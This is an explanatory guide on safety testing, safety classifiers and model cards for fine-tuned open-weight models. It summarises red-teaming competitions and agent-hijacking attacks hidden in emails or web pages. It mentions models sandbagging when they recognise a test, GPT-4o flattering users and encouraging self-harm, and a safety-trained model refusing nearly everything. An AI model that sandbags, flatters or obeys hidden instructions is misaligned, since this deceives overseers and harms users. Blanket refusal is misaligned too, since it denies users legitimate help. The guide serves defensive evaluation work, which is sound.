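In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, researchers at the National Research Council Canada examined how much chance affects these scores. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model separately on two datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They trained each combination five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 100. Another 50 checkpoints came from training Llama on its own answers to the questions in those datasets, which did much less damage to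 its safety.

They gave every checkpoint the 440 SORRY-Bench requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0 it always picks the most probable token, while at 0.7 it sometimes picks a less probable one, as most chatbots do. A separate model trained for the purpose judged whether each answer fulfilled the request.

Fine-tuning on the datasets' original answers substantially increased harmful compliance for every combination of model and dataset, so the general finding does not depend on a single run. The size of the increase was much less stable. The largest spread was among Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes, which scored between 0.73 and 0.82 at temperature 0.7 although only the seed differed. On 440 requests, that is about 40 harmful answers. Some of this difference may come from random sampling during the test, since repeated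 tests of a single model also gave different scores. Those scores varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals.

The harness's usual error estimate does not capture this. By default, it calculates how much a score would vary with a different sample of similar questions. For 440 requests and a score of 0.78, the standard error is

√(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 440) ≈ 0.02,

which gives a 95% margin of about four percentage points either way. The effects of the seed and the temperature come on top of that, as do any mistakes by the judge.

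How many times a fine-tuner should train and test a model depends on the question. Someone comparing two ways of protecting a model's refusals needs several training runs of each, because a single lucky seed could make the worse method look better. The Canadian researchers prefer five runs of one model to one run each of five models. Someone about to publish a finished model does not need to retrain it, since users will only get that one version. But one test is not enough. If a model fulfils a particular harmful request one time in five, a single test misses the problem 80% of the time, and five tests still miss it 33% of the time. One of the fine-tuned Llama models refused a request for racist abuse in one run and wrote the abuse in another.

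Temperature also makes it harder to compare results from different studies. The Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the Mistral models showed no clear difference. A fine-tuner who tests only at 0 might publish a reassuring score for a setting that few users choose. The researchers recommend testing at every setting available to users. Users of an open model can choose any setting, so in practice this means testing a few typical values and some extreme ones.

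Five runs of SORRY-Bench require 2,200 answers, which is not much for a small model on a rented graphics processor. Open models are also simpler to test than hosted ones because no company can interrupt tests on downloaded weights. When the Canadian team ran the benchmark on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, and they had to leave out ten questions.

### Software for longer tests

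Some failures appear only after several exchanges or when a model can use tools. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, lets testers script such tests, run them many times and record the results. Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, automates more of the work. One language model plays the user and invents the situations, and another scores how the tested model behaves. This requires less planning than writing a benchmark, but the results depend on the models chosen for these two roles.

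### DEF CON and the difference between a trick and a flaw

The first large public test of language models took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. Humane Intelligence, SeedAI and the AI Village organised it, and OODA Loop describes it as the first public red-teaming event for closed models. About 2,200 people took part, according to CyberScoop. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) reports that they had 20 challenges to choose from. One contestant got a chatbot to reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. Others found caste discrimination against a job candidate, inconsistent translations, and a reference to a nonexistent 28th amendment to the US Constitution.

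The organisers planned to give the conversations to researchers that September and publish a dataset a year later, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. It is unclear which findings led to changes in the models, but the companies ran the chatbots on their own servers, so they could have changed the models for every user at once.

The 2024 event is more relevant to fine-tuners because its target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, participants practised reporting flaws in a single model, whereas the previous year's had searched for individual prompts that made a model misbehave. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) reports that 495 hackers took part. They could win cash by showing that OLMo's documentation needed to disclose more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards.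 A panel from the model's own safety programme decided which reports deserved a change and a payment.

The winner of the prize for the best single submission explained the rules in an account for CSET. A report had to show that the model did worse than stated in its model card, and one harmful answer was not enough. For example, if the stated refusal rate for one kind of question was at least 95%, a participant had to show that the true rate was lower. On the second day, the organisers added a higher prize tier for substantial flaws, which required hundreds of samples.

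Testing the refusal rate claimed in a model card takes many questions. If a model refuses 95% of harmful questions, as its card claims, it still has about a one in four chance of answering two or more out of 20, so two harmful answers in 20 are weak evidence against the card. Twenty harmful answers in 200 are the same proportion but much stronger evidence, because a model with a 95% refusal rate would give at least 20 well under 1% of the time.

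The winner first found a way past OLMo's safeguards and earned a small bounty, but the winning report was about OLMo giving legal advice. Some of the advice was false, and OLMo described laws that do not exist. The model card had not mentioned legal advice. After the report, the Allen Institute added a warning that the model might accidentally give professional advice and that such advice was no substitute for a qualified person's.

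The warning is useful to anyone deciding whether to build a legal assistant on OLMo, but it did not change the model's answers. The judges had trouble assessing samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean, so the organisers began requiring reports in English. This made it harder to report flaws that mainly affect speakers of other languages.

### OpenAI's open challenge on gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and a larger model on 5 August 2025 and opened a public red-teaming challenge on the smaller one the same day. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced $500,000 in prizes and promised a report and an open dataset of tests based on the confirmed findings. Participants had three weeks and could inspect the weights, but the rules, reproduced in *Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), barred them from retraining the model or changing its parameters.

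Each team could submit up to five findings with reproducible evidence. The organisers were looking for failures such as deception, sabotage, unsafe use of tools, leaks of private data, and sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, scored each finding from 0 to 10 on five criteria: the severity of the harm, the number of people it could affect, novelty, ease of reproduction, and how much the finding taught about red-teaming. They also graded the clarity of the report. Ten winners were to receive $50,000 each.

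More than 5,900 people signed up for OpenAI's gpt-oss red-teaming challenge, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an article by the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) celebrating its team's result. There were more than 600 submissions, according to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, so most people who signed up probably never submitted anything. Fifteen teams presented their work at a closing workshop in October.

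The failures included ways around the model's safety rules, leaks of documents that an application had supplied to the model, and sandbagging when the model seemed to recognise a test. The Munich team studied weaknesses in safeguards that depend on the model reasoning about a policy before it answers. ndurner's favourite among the winning and commended projects found a failure that also affected OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. OpenAI could correct that model on its own servers, so an attack found on an open model may have helped protect users of a closed one. It is unclear whether OpenAI fixed any of the flaws in a later model, or whether it published the promised report and dataset.

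In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025), who has led red-teaming at a technology company, welcomed the challenge but criticised its emphasis on new discoveries. Weedon asked what OpenAI had done about problems it already knew of, such as harmful misinformation and weaker performance in some languages. Weedon also wanted OpenAI to explain who decides which risks matter and whether reports lead to changes or only to more documentation. The scoring rules support the criticism about new discoveries, because a known failure earned no novelty points however many people it affected.

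For fine-tuners, the ban on retraining was an even bigger limitation. The rule made sense for a contest about the official model, since anyone can train a model to misbehave. But it also excluded accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, the failure most likely to affect a derivative. A company that trained gpt-oss-20b on its customer service records would still have had to test the result itself.

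### Competitions on AI agents

More recent competitions have focused on agents, AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute helped pay for it and reviewed appeals against the automated judging, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the other sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks, about 3%, made an agent break its operator's rules. Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works.

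Gray Swan also hosted a competition on agent hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent reads. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes it in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post probably from early 2026. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded at least once against every model. Success rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always more secure.

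After the competition, researchers tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that worked on well-defended models often worked on weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. A fine-tuner could therefore learn more from a small set of attacks that beat a strong model than from a large set that beat weak ones. CAISI receives the competition data and plans to use it to improve its own tests. It reports how often attacks succeeded but not which weaknesses the developers then fixed.

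EleutherAI's Summer of Open AI Research, on which it published a retrospective in May 2026, is a community programme that brings people into research projects. It has no bounty or reporting scheme for faulty models.

### Who should hear about a flaw that nobody can recall?

In ordinary software security, a researcher usually tells the developer first and publishes the details once a fix is available. This also works for a hosted AI model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. A developer can release a corrected open model, but the old copies and their derivatives still work. Each fine-tuner has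 to hear about the new version, train it again on their own data and persuade users to switch.

The upstream developer is still the best first recipient of a report, because it can correct the next release, revise the model card and warn the companies that host the model. The makers of derivative models need the report just as much, but none of the competitions had a procedure for telling them, and the developer may not know who they are. A published set of tests would be more useful to them than a private report, since they could run the tests on their own versions. In OpenAI's challenge, findings stayed private until the deadline, which stopped teams from copying each other but gave fine-tuners no set period to prepare.

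Publishing a flaw also helps attackers, but how much depends on the flaw. Someone who has the weights and wants harmful answers gains little from a published way around the refusals, because a small amount of fine-tuning removes them anyway. The danger is greater for a company that runs an open model behind its own website. Its users can't retrain the model, but they can try a published attack that the company may not have heard of. There is a good case for telling hosting companies and the makers of popular derivatives about such attacks first, and publishing the exact method later, if at all.

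There is little reason to delay disclosing a flaw like OLMo's false legal advice, because it harms people who use the model in good faith, and they can protect themselves only if they know about it.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to find flaws before release. OpenAI asked outside experts to review how it had tested gpt-oss for misuse while it could still change its plans. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones, for example by correcting a biology test that had overstated the models' performance. These changes improved the risk assessment, not the model, but OpenAI had the results when it decided whether to publish the weights. Fine-tuners have the same opportunity before they upload a derivative, and lose it once other people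 download and modify it.

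## Screening inputs and outputs with an open safety classifier

Tests can show that a model answers harmful requests, but they do not stop it from doing so. To help prevent those answers, an operator, meaning whoever runs the model for other people, can add a safety classifier. The classifier labels the messages going into the main model, the answers coming out, or both. Based on those labels, the operator's software can block a message, send it to a person for review, or only record it.

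The classifier has its own weights, so fine-tuning the main model on questions about phone networks does not affect it. It also works with any model that produces text. Screening the input takes less compute, because the main model never has to answer a blocked request, but it misses innocent-looking questions that get harmful answers. Screening the output catches some of those answers. Meta recommends doing both, according to a copy of its safety project's page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

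### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Before Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, developers could use services built to moderate social media, such as Google's Perspective API. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Llama Guard* that those services had fixed policies and did not distinguish a user's question from a model's answer. The researchers fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, to screen questions and answers as separate tasks, using a policy supplied each time it runs.

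Llama Guard's prompt has four parts. The first specifies whether to judge the user or the AI system. The second lists and describes the forbidden categories. The third contains the conversation, and the fourth sets the form of the reply. The first line of the reply must be "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the violated categories. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI system suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the question safe and the answer unsafe, under "criminal planning".

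The other five original categories were violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm. Some descriptions are strict. For example, when a user expresses an intent to self-harm, any answer that does not link to health resources counts as unsafe, even if it is entirely supportive.

An operator can also use the probability behind the verdict:

score = probability that the first token of the reply is "unsafe".

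Suppose Llama Guard gives a question about picking locks a score of 0.30. An operator who blocks scores above 0.5 would let the question through, while one who blocks scores above 0.2 would stop it. Operators can set such a threshold only if their software returns the score. The Mozilla.ai library any-guardrail returns Llama Guard's verdict and categories but no score, according to the library's *Llama Guard* page, so its users have no threshold to adjust.

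Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompts with responses to train Llama Guard, and the researchers kept a quarter of them for testing. To make the model follow the list of categories in its prompt, they sometimes removed the categories that an example violated and changed the example's label to "safe". An operator should therefore be able to delete a category and have Llama Guard stop flagging it.

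Adding new categories works less reliably. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on a dataset that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. They measured average precision, which summarises performance over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories and a few examples of each. OpenAI's own service scored 0.856. The improvements are small, which suggests that much of Llama Guard's performance came from its training rather than from the policy in the prompt.

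### What Meta maintains now

Version 2 followed in 2024, with Llama 3. Version 3 came in three sizes, one of which could also read images, and used a standard list of hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons. Meta released version 4 on 29 April 2025, according to Nvidia's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. It is a 12-billion-parameter model cut down from Llama 4 Scout. Meta writes in *Model Cards & Prompt formats* that it classifies text and images together, runs on a single graphics processor and can replace the two larger version 3 models.

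Llama Guard 4 still seems to be the latest version. In August 2026, the menu on Meta's developer site listed no version after it. That month, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes as a 30-billion-parameter model for running AI agents locally. It is unclear whether Meta plans a new classifier for it. Llama Guard 4 can screen Muse Glimmer's text, but it is more than a year older, and people keep finding new ways to phrase harmful requests.

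Operators can update the classifier themselves by fine-tuning it. When Inan and colleagues trained the first version on a fifth of ToxicChat, a set of labelled messages to a chatbot, it did as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on the whole set.

Meta also publishes two much smaller classifiers, described in *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, that look for attempts to override a model's instructions, including instructions hidden in a document. The classifiers have 86 million and 22 million parameters, label text "benign" or "malicious", and need no policy. They read at most 512 tokens at a time, so an operator has to split a longer document and check each part.

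### Models that read the operator's own policy

Llama Guard 4's default policy forbids specialised medical advice, which a medical chatbot is built to give. The operator could delete that category, but might prefer a more specific rule, such as one that allows general information about a drug but blocks dosing advice for children. The operator can write such a rule into Llama Guard's prompt, though Meta did not train the model on it.

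OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for operators who want to write their own rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then gives its conclusion. The policy can also cover problems outside safety in the usual sense, such as posts about cheating on a gaming forum or fake reviews on a shop's site.

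A conventional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy, not from the policy itself, so changing a rule means labelling new examples and retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator edits the written policy instead. If the model wrongly flags a message, the operator can also read its reasoning and clarify the sentence in the policy that caused the mistake.

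OpenAI developed the release with ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools for online platforms. ROOST helped find out what developers needed, tested the model and worked on its documentation. The chat platform Discord was also among the early testers. ROOST runs a community where people who use open models for moderation can share results. Its *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* argues that platforms may have to change their policies quickly when new harms appear.

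OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and fits on one H100, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token. Operators have to provide the hardware, because OpenAI does not serve either model through its own interface. In June 2026, OpenAI still called them a research preview.

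OpenAI saves computing power in its own products by screening in two stages, much like the training-data filter in Deep Ignorance. Small, fast classifiers pick out messages on sensitive subjects, and a reasoning model examines only those. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing power in some recent launches.

Setting a threshold is also harder for a model that reasons. By the time gpt-oss-safeguard writes its verdict, its reasoning has usually determined the answer, so the probability of the final word is likely of little use for identifying borderline cases. An operator who wants a stricter or more lenient classifier has to rewrite the policy and test it again.

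### Stopping an answer while the model writes it

Most chatbots display an answer as they generate it. A classifier that judges only complete answers forces the operator either to hold the answer back until it is finished or to check it after the user has started reading. Checking repeatedly is possible but wasteful. If a classifier rereads a 1,024-token answer from the beginning after every 32 tokens, it processes

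32 + 64 + 96 + … + 1,024 = 16,896 tokens,

over 16 times the length of the answer.

Alibaba's Qwen team addressed this with the streaming variant of Qwen3Guard (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). It processes each token once, as the main model produces it, and immediately labels the text so far. The other variant, which is generative, classifies whole texts, as Llama Guard does. Both come in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

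To train the streaming variant, the team had to know where in a harmful answer the harm began. They cut each answer off after every token and had several models continue it. A token counted as harmful if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or debatable and a large Qwen model also judged the text up to that point unsafe. The first such token marked the start of the harm. In use, the classifier flags an answer only after it judges two tokens in a row harmful, so a single misjudged token does not interrupt the answer.

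The team tested this on 813 answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. The classifier's first flag fell within that sentence in 86% of cases. It had more trouble with models that write out their reasoning before answering, where it detected the harm within 128 tokens about two-thirds of the time. Overall, the streaming variant was about two points less accurate than the generative one.

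*NExT-Guard* (2026) proposes a streaming classifier that needs no training and no labels for individual tokens, which take a lot of work to produce. In its tests of existing streaming classifiers, one flag at any point makes the whole answer count as unsafe, so longer answers have more chances of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless sentence in 500, and its mistakes were independent, it would interrupt almost 10% of harmless answers with 50 sentences.

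### Language and the choice between them

Meta optimised Llama Guard 4 for English and leaves it to developers to test other languages. Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects. The table shows the Qwen team's results on a multilingual test of model answers. The scores are F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are truly harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

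| Classifier | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.7 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 65.8 | 69.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.4 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 75.7 | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 78.4 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 78.2 |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor in all five languages, so an operator with Arabic-speaking users might lose accuracy by following Meta's advice to upgrade. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, uses the 8B version of Qwen3Guard.

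Alibaba ran these tests on its own product, and one of its headline figures is flattering. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that some policies allow and others forbid. Strict mode treats this content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. The report gives the 8B model an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English tests of user prompts, but that average uses whichever mode did better on each test, which an operator couldn't know in advance. Strict mode alone averages 86.2 and loose mode 86.3, slightly below the 87.0 of an older classifier, PolyGuard. The 8B model has a clearer lead on English model answers, with 83.6 in strict mode against 79.9 for the best earlier classifier.

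For a small company with customers in several languages, the 0.6B version of Qwen3Guard is probably the best place to start, because it is cheap to run and did well in languages other than English. Llama Guard 4 makes more sense for an English-language service where users upload images. gpt-oss-safeguard suits a platform with unusual or changing rules, if it can tolerate the delay. OpenAI's announcement gives no results by language, so operators would need to test that themselves.

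### A comparison of fourteen classifiers

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 open classifiers on 79,331 English samples from four public datasets, with about 55% of the samples labelled unsafe. They ranked the classifiers by recall, the share of unsafe samples each one caught, arguing that missing harmful content is worse than flagging harmless content. The 4B version of Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, at 83.97%. Llama Guard 4 missed two-thirds of the unsafe samples, and the 20B version of gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75%. Across all 14 classifiers, model size had no significant relationship with recall.

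The paper does not report false positive rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures. Qwen3Guard correctly flagged 83.97% of 43,393 unsafe samples, or about 36,437. Since these made up 68.79% of everything it flagged, it must also have flagged about 16,530 of the 35,938 safe samples, or 46%. The table shows the same calculation for seven of the classifiers, in percent.

| Classifier | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
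|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84.0 | 68.8 | 46 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 77.3 | 74.9 | 31 |
| WildGuard 7B | 73.8 | 72.9 | 33 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 68.8 | 76.8 | 25 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5 | 82.2 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33.3 | 78.5 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 24.9 | 80.7 | 7 |

A chart in the paper implies higher rates for some classifiers, including 27% for Llama Guard 4 and 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard. Those higher rates are inconsistent with the accuracy the paper reports for the same models, so the lower rates are more likely to be right.

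A classifier that flags nearly half of all safe samples would be unusable in most products. Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on counting its "controversial" label as unsafe. When Harsh and colleagues counted it as safe, recall fell to 46.75% and precision rose to 89.12%, which implies a false positive rate of about 7%. Qwen3Guard would then have ranked tenth. It would still have caught far more unsafe samples than gpt-oss-safeguard did at a similar false positive rate, so strictness explains only part of its lead.

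### Do the labels match the policies?

About 85% of the samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text. Harsh and colleagues labelled a sample unsafe if Google's Perspective API scored it above 0.5 for toxicity or a related quality such as profanity. Nobody judged these samples under the policy of any of the 14 classifiers. Llama Guard 4 has no category for profanity or ordinary insults. It flagged 12% of the samples in the profanity category and 19% of those in harassment, compared with 81% for violence. The researchers suspect that it relies on keywords, but a simpler explanation is that its policy allows much of what Perspective scores as toxic.

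Many of the labels are also borderline. At a cut-off of 0.4, 51,102 of the 67,521 web samples would count as unsafe, but at 0.6 only 13,589 would. More than half the web samples scored between those cut-offs, where a small change in the score would reverse the label. All the safe samples come from this collection, and 79% of them scored above 0.3. Qwen3Guard's 46% false positive rate was therefore measured on mostly borderline text, and it should be much lower on ordinary questions to a customer service bot.

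Another problem is that each web sample is the beginning of a passage, but its label averages Perspective's scores for the beginning and the continuation. The researchers write that they tested only prompts. If the classifiers did not see the continuation, some of them missed harm that was not in the text they received.

The other three datasets contain only unsafe samples, mostly closer to what people might ask a chatbot. The table shows the percentage recall on each dataset, with the number of samples in brackets.

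| Classifier | Web text (67,521) | BeaverTails (11,553) | HarmBench (103) | StrongREJECT (154) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 80.1 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 54.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 66.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 22.0 | 63.1 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 20.2 | 36.3 | 80.6 | 83.1 |

Llama Guard 4 looks much better on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which consist of requests for harmful help. Qwen3Guard missed 70 of the 154 StrongREJECT requests, all of which WildGuard caught. Operators mainly worried about such requests would choose a different classifier from operators who want to remove abusive language.

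Mismatched labels do not fully explain the poor results. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard also did poorly on BeaverTails, which people labelled by hand and on which two other classifiers caught over 93% of harmful examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard result depends on the policies that Harsh and colleagues wrote for it. Better wording might have helped, but most operators would also be writing a policy for the first time.

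The Qwen team found the same disagreement between policies. On Aegis, a strict test set, the 8B model's F1 was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, while on OpenAI's more permissive set the scores were 68.8 and 81.3. An operator can learn more from testing classifiers on a few hundred of their own users' messages, labelled under their own rules, than from any of these rankings.

### What a threshold does to 100,000 requests

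Most requests to a typical service are harmless, and this changes what a classifier's scores mean in practice. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 84%, as in the comparison, and an assumed false positive rate of 5%. Of the 1,000 harmful requests, it catches 840 and misses 160. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 harmless ones, or 4,950. Only

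840 ÷ (840 + 4,950) ≈ 14.5%

of the flagged requests are harmful. If the service blocks everything the classifier flags, six out of seven blocked requests are harmless.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The middle row of this table repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same classifier.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Caught | Missed | Harmless flagged |
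|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% | 20% | 950 | 50 | 19,800 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 5% | 840 | 160 | 4,950 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 1% | 700 | 300 | 990 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 110 more harmful requests and flags 14,850 more harmless ones, or 135 for each additional catch. That might be acceptable if the harm is suicide and flagged users see a helpline number, but it would be absurd if the harm is swearing and flagged users lose their accounts.

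The threshold should depend on how bad each mistake is. If the score were a true probability of harm, the operator should flag a request whenever

score > cost of a false flag ÷ (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 0.02. However, raw scores are rarely true probabilities. Nearly half of the prompts in the first Llama Guard's training data were harmful. If its scores were accurate for that mixture, a score of 0.5 would mean only about a 1% chance of harm in a service where 1% of requests are harmful. The operator therefore needs to set the threshold by testing it on real traffic.

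A second classifier can improve both numbers. Suppose a slower model rechecks the 5,790 flagged requests, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. The service then blocks 756 harmful requests and about 248 harmless ones, so three out of four blocked requests are harmful. The slower model processes less than 6% of the traffic. This calculation assumes the two classifiers make different mistakes, which may not be true if they were trained on similar data.

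Recall also overstates the protection against a determined user. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries five phrasings of a harmful request has a 58% chance of getting at least one past a classifier with 84% recall. An attacker can improve those odds by downloading the same classifier and practising on it in private. Operators can respond by watching for accounts that are flagged several times.

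### The operator can switch it off

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the classifier out or delete the line of code that calls it. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that developers decide "how, if at all," to use the classifier's conclusions. A classifier therefore protects against an operator's users and the main model's mistakes, but not against an operator who wants harmful answers.

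One reply to this objection is that most operators are willing to run the classifier. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model does not want it to insult customers or explain how to make a weapon, and may face lawsuits or lose business if it does. Its users cannot turn the classifier off. This is a good reply for companies, and a safeguard that helps willing operators is worth having even if others ignore it.

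There is no good estimate of how many operators are willing to run a safety classifier, and the early testers of gpt-oss-safeguard are weak evidence because they volunteered. Willing operators may also give up on a classifier that delays every answer or blocks too many legitimate customers. People who run a model on their own laptop are both operator and user, so they would have to install the classifier themselves, and someone who downloads a model advertised as uncensored is unlikely to do that.

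A fine-tuner can make a classifier's judgement harder to remove by using it during training. The Qwen team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely. When Qwen3Guard's safety rating was the only one used, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything, and its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team added a rating for helpfulness and a penalty for refusals, the share of answers WildGuard judged safe rose from 64.7% to 98.1%, and the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. Under a stricter judge, the safe share was 86.5%. Everyone who downloads the model gets this behaviour because it is part of the weights, although further fine-tuning could weaken it like any other safety training.

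A separate classifier is not part of the model's weights, so when a fine-tuner uploads a derivative, the people who download it get the model without the filter and may not know that there was one.

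## Documenting a model and passing on its terms of use

A model card is a document that describes a model's origin, use and limits. People who download a derivative have to learn from its card what its maker trained it on, whether anyone tested its refusals, and what its licence forbids, because they can't tell from the weights. On Hugging Face, the card is a text file that appears on the model's page. It starts with a short machine-readable header with fields for the licence, the training datasets and the original model.

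### What a useful safety section contains

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) proposes a detailed template for documenting safety. It begins with the model's origin: the exact version of the base model, any merging, and any other model that supplied training data or feedback. Fine-tuners can easily forget the models that supplied only data, because no weights came from them. But a model trained on answers from Google's Gemini, for instance, may also pick up Gemini's patterns of refusal.

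The next part covers the model's safety training and whether people or another model provided the feedback. Developers then report how the model responds to direct harmful requests, reworded ones, role-play, and conversations that escalate over several turns. They also state how many prompts they used, who or what judged the responses, and when they ran the tests. The remaining parts cover known failures and anything nobody tested.

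Chae and colleagues criticise disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content". That warning applies to any language model, so it doesn't help anyone choose between two of them. The telecom experiments by Djuhera and colleagues would support a more useful statement: after training on 600,000 telecom questions, this version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave unsafe answers to 27.0% of the DirectHarm prompts, up from 11.3%, as judged by Llama Guard. Anyone with the weights could repeat that test. A company planning to use the model would also learn that it needed to restore the model's refusals or add a classifier.

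*Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces anonymised examples of both styles. One card warns that the model may "contain stereotypes" and "make errors", but gives no measurements. Another describes a test in which the developers showed the model pictures of people and asked it to write a CV, a dating profile or an account of a recent arrest for each person, to find out whether its answers varied with gender and race. This second card also discloses that the model offers medical diagnoses when prompted.

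Under Chae and colleagues' template, fine-tuners may refer to the original model's safety card but should not copy it, because its results apply only to that release. The template also requires them to repeat the safety tests after any significant change. This is good advice, since even harmless training data can weaken refusals. But the template has dozens of entries, so few hobbyists will complete it. They could instead cover the essentials in a paragraph that names the exact original model and the training data, gives results for both models on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones, and lists what they did not test.

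### What the most downloaded models document

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026.

| What the model has | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The figure of 75.2% is probably too high. The researchers searched the cards for keywords based on risk categories from NIST, the US standards agency, and appear to have counted any card with at least one match. Some keywords are ordinary words, such as "capabilities", which counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A card that mentions only a model's coding capabilities would therefore match both. These were the two most common categories, with 288 and 256 models, though it is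 unlikely that as many as 256 cards discuss weapons.

Popularity did not predict how much developers documented, as downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of keywords. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. However, all 500 models are popular, and they could still differ greatly in documentation from the millions of models that hardly anyone downloads.

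### What ordinary derivatives document

Han and Takahashi measured the documentation of more typical derivatives while choosing models for their safety audit. They collected the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters and kept those that contained keywords about fine-tuning or safety. They then used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to judge whether each remaining card documented four things: the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety-related intent or measures. The table gives the number of cards judged to document each one, as a percentage of all the derivatives collected.

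| Derivatives of | Number | Task | Method | Dataset | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models with 1–2 billion parameters | 2,688 | 39.7 | 39.4 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
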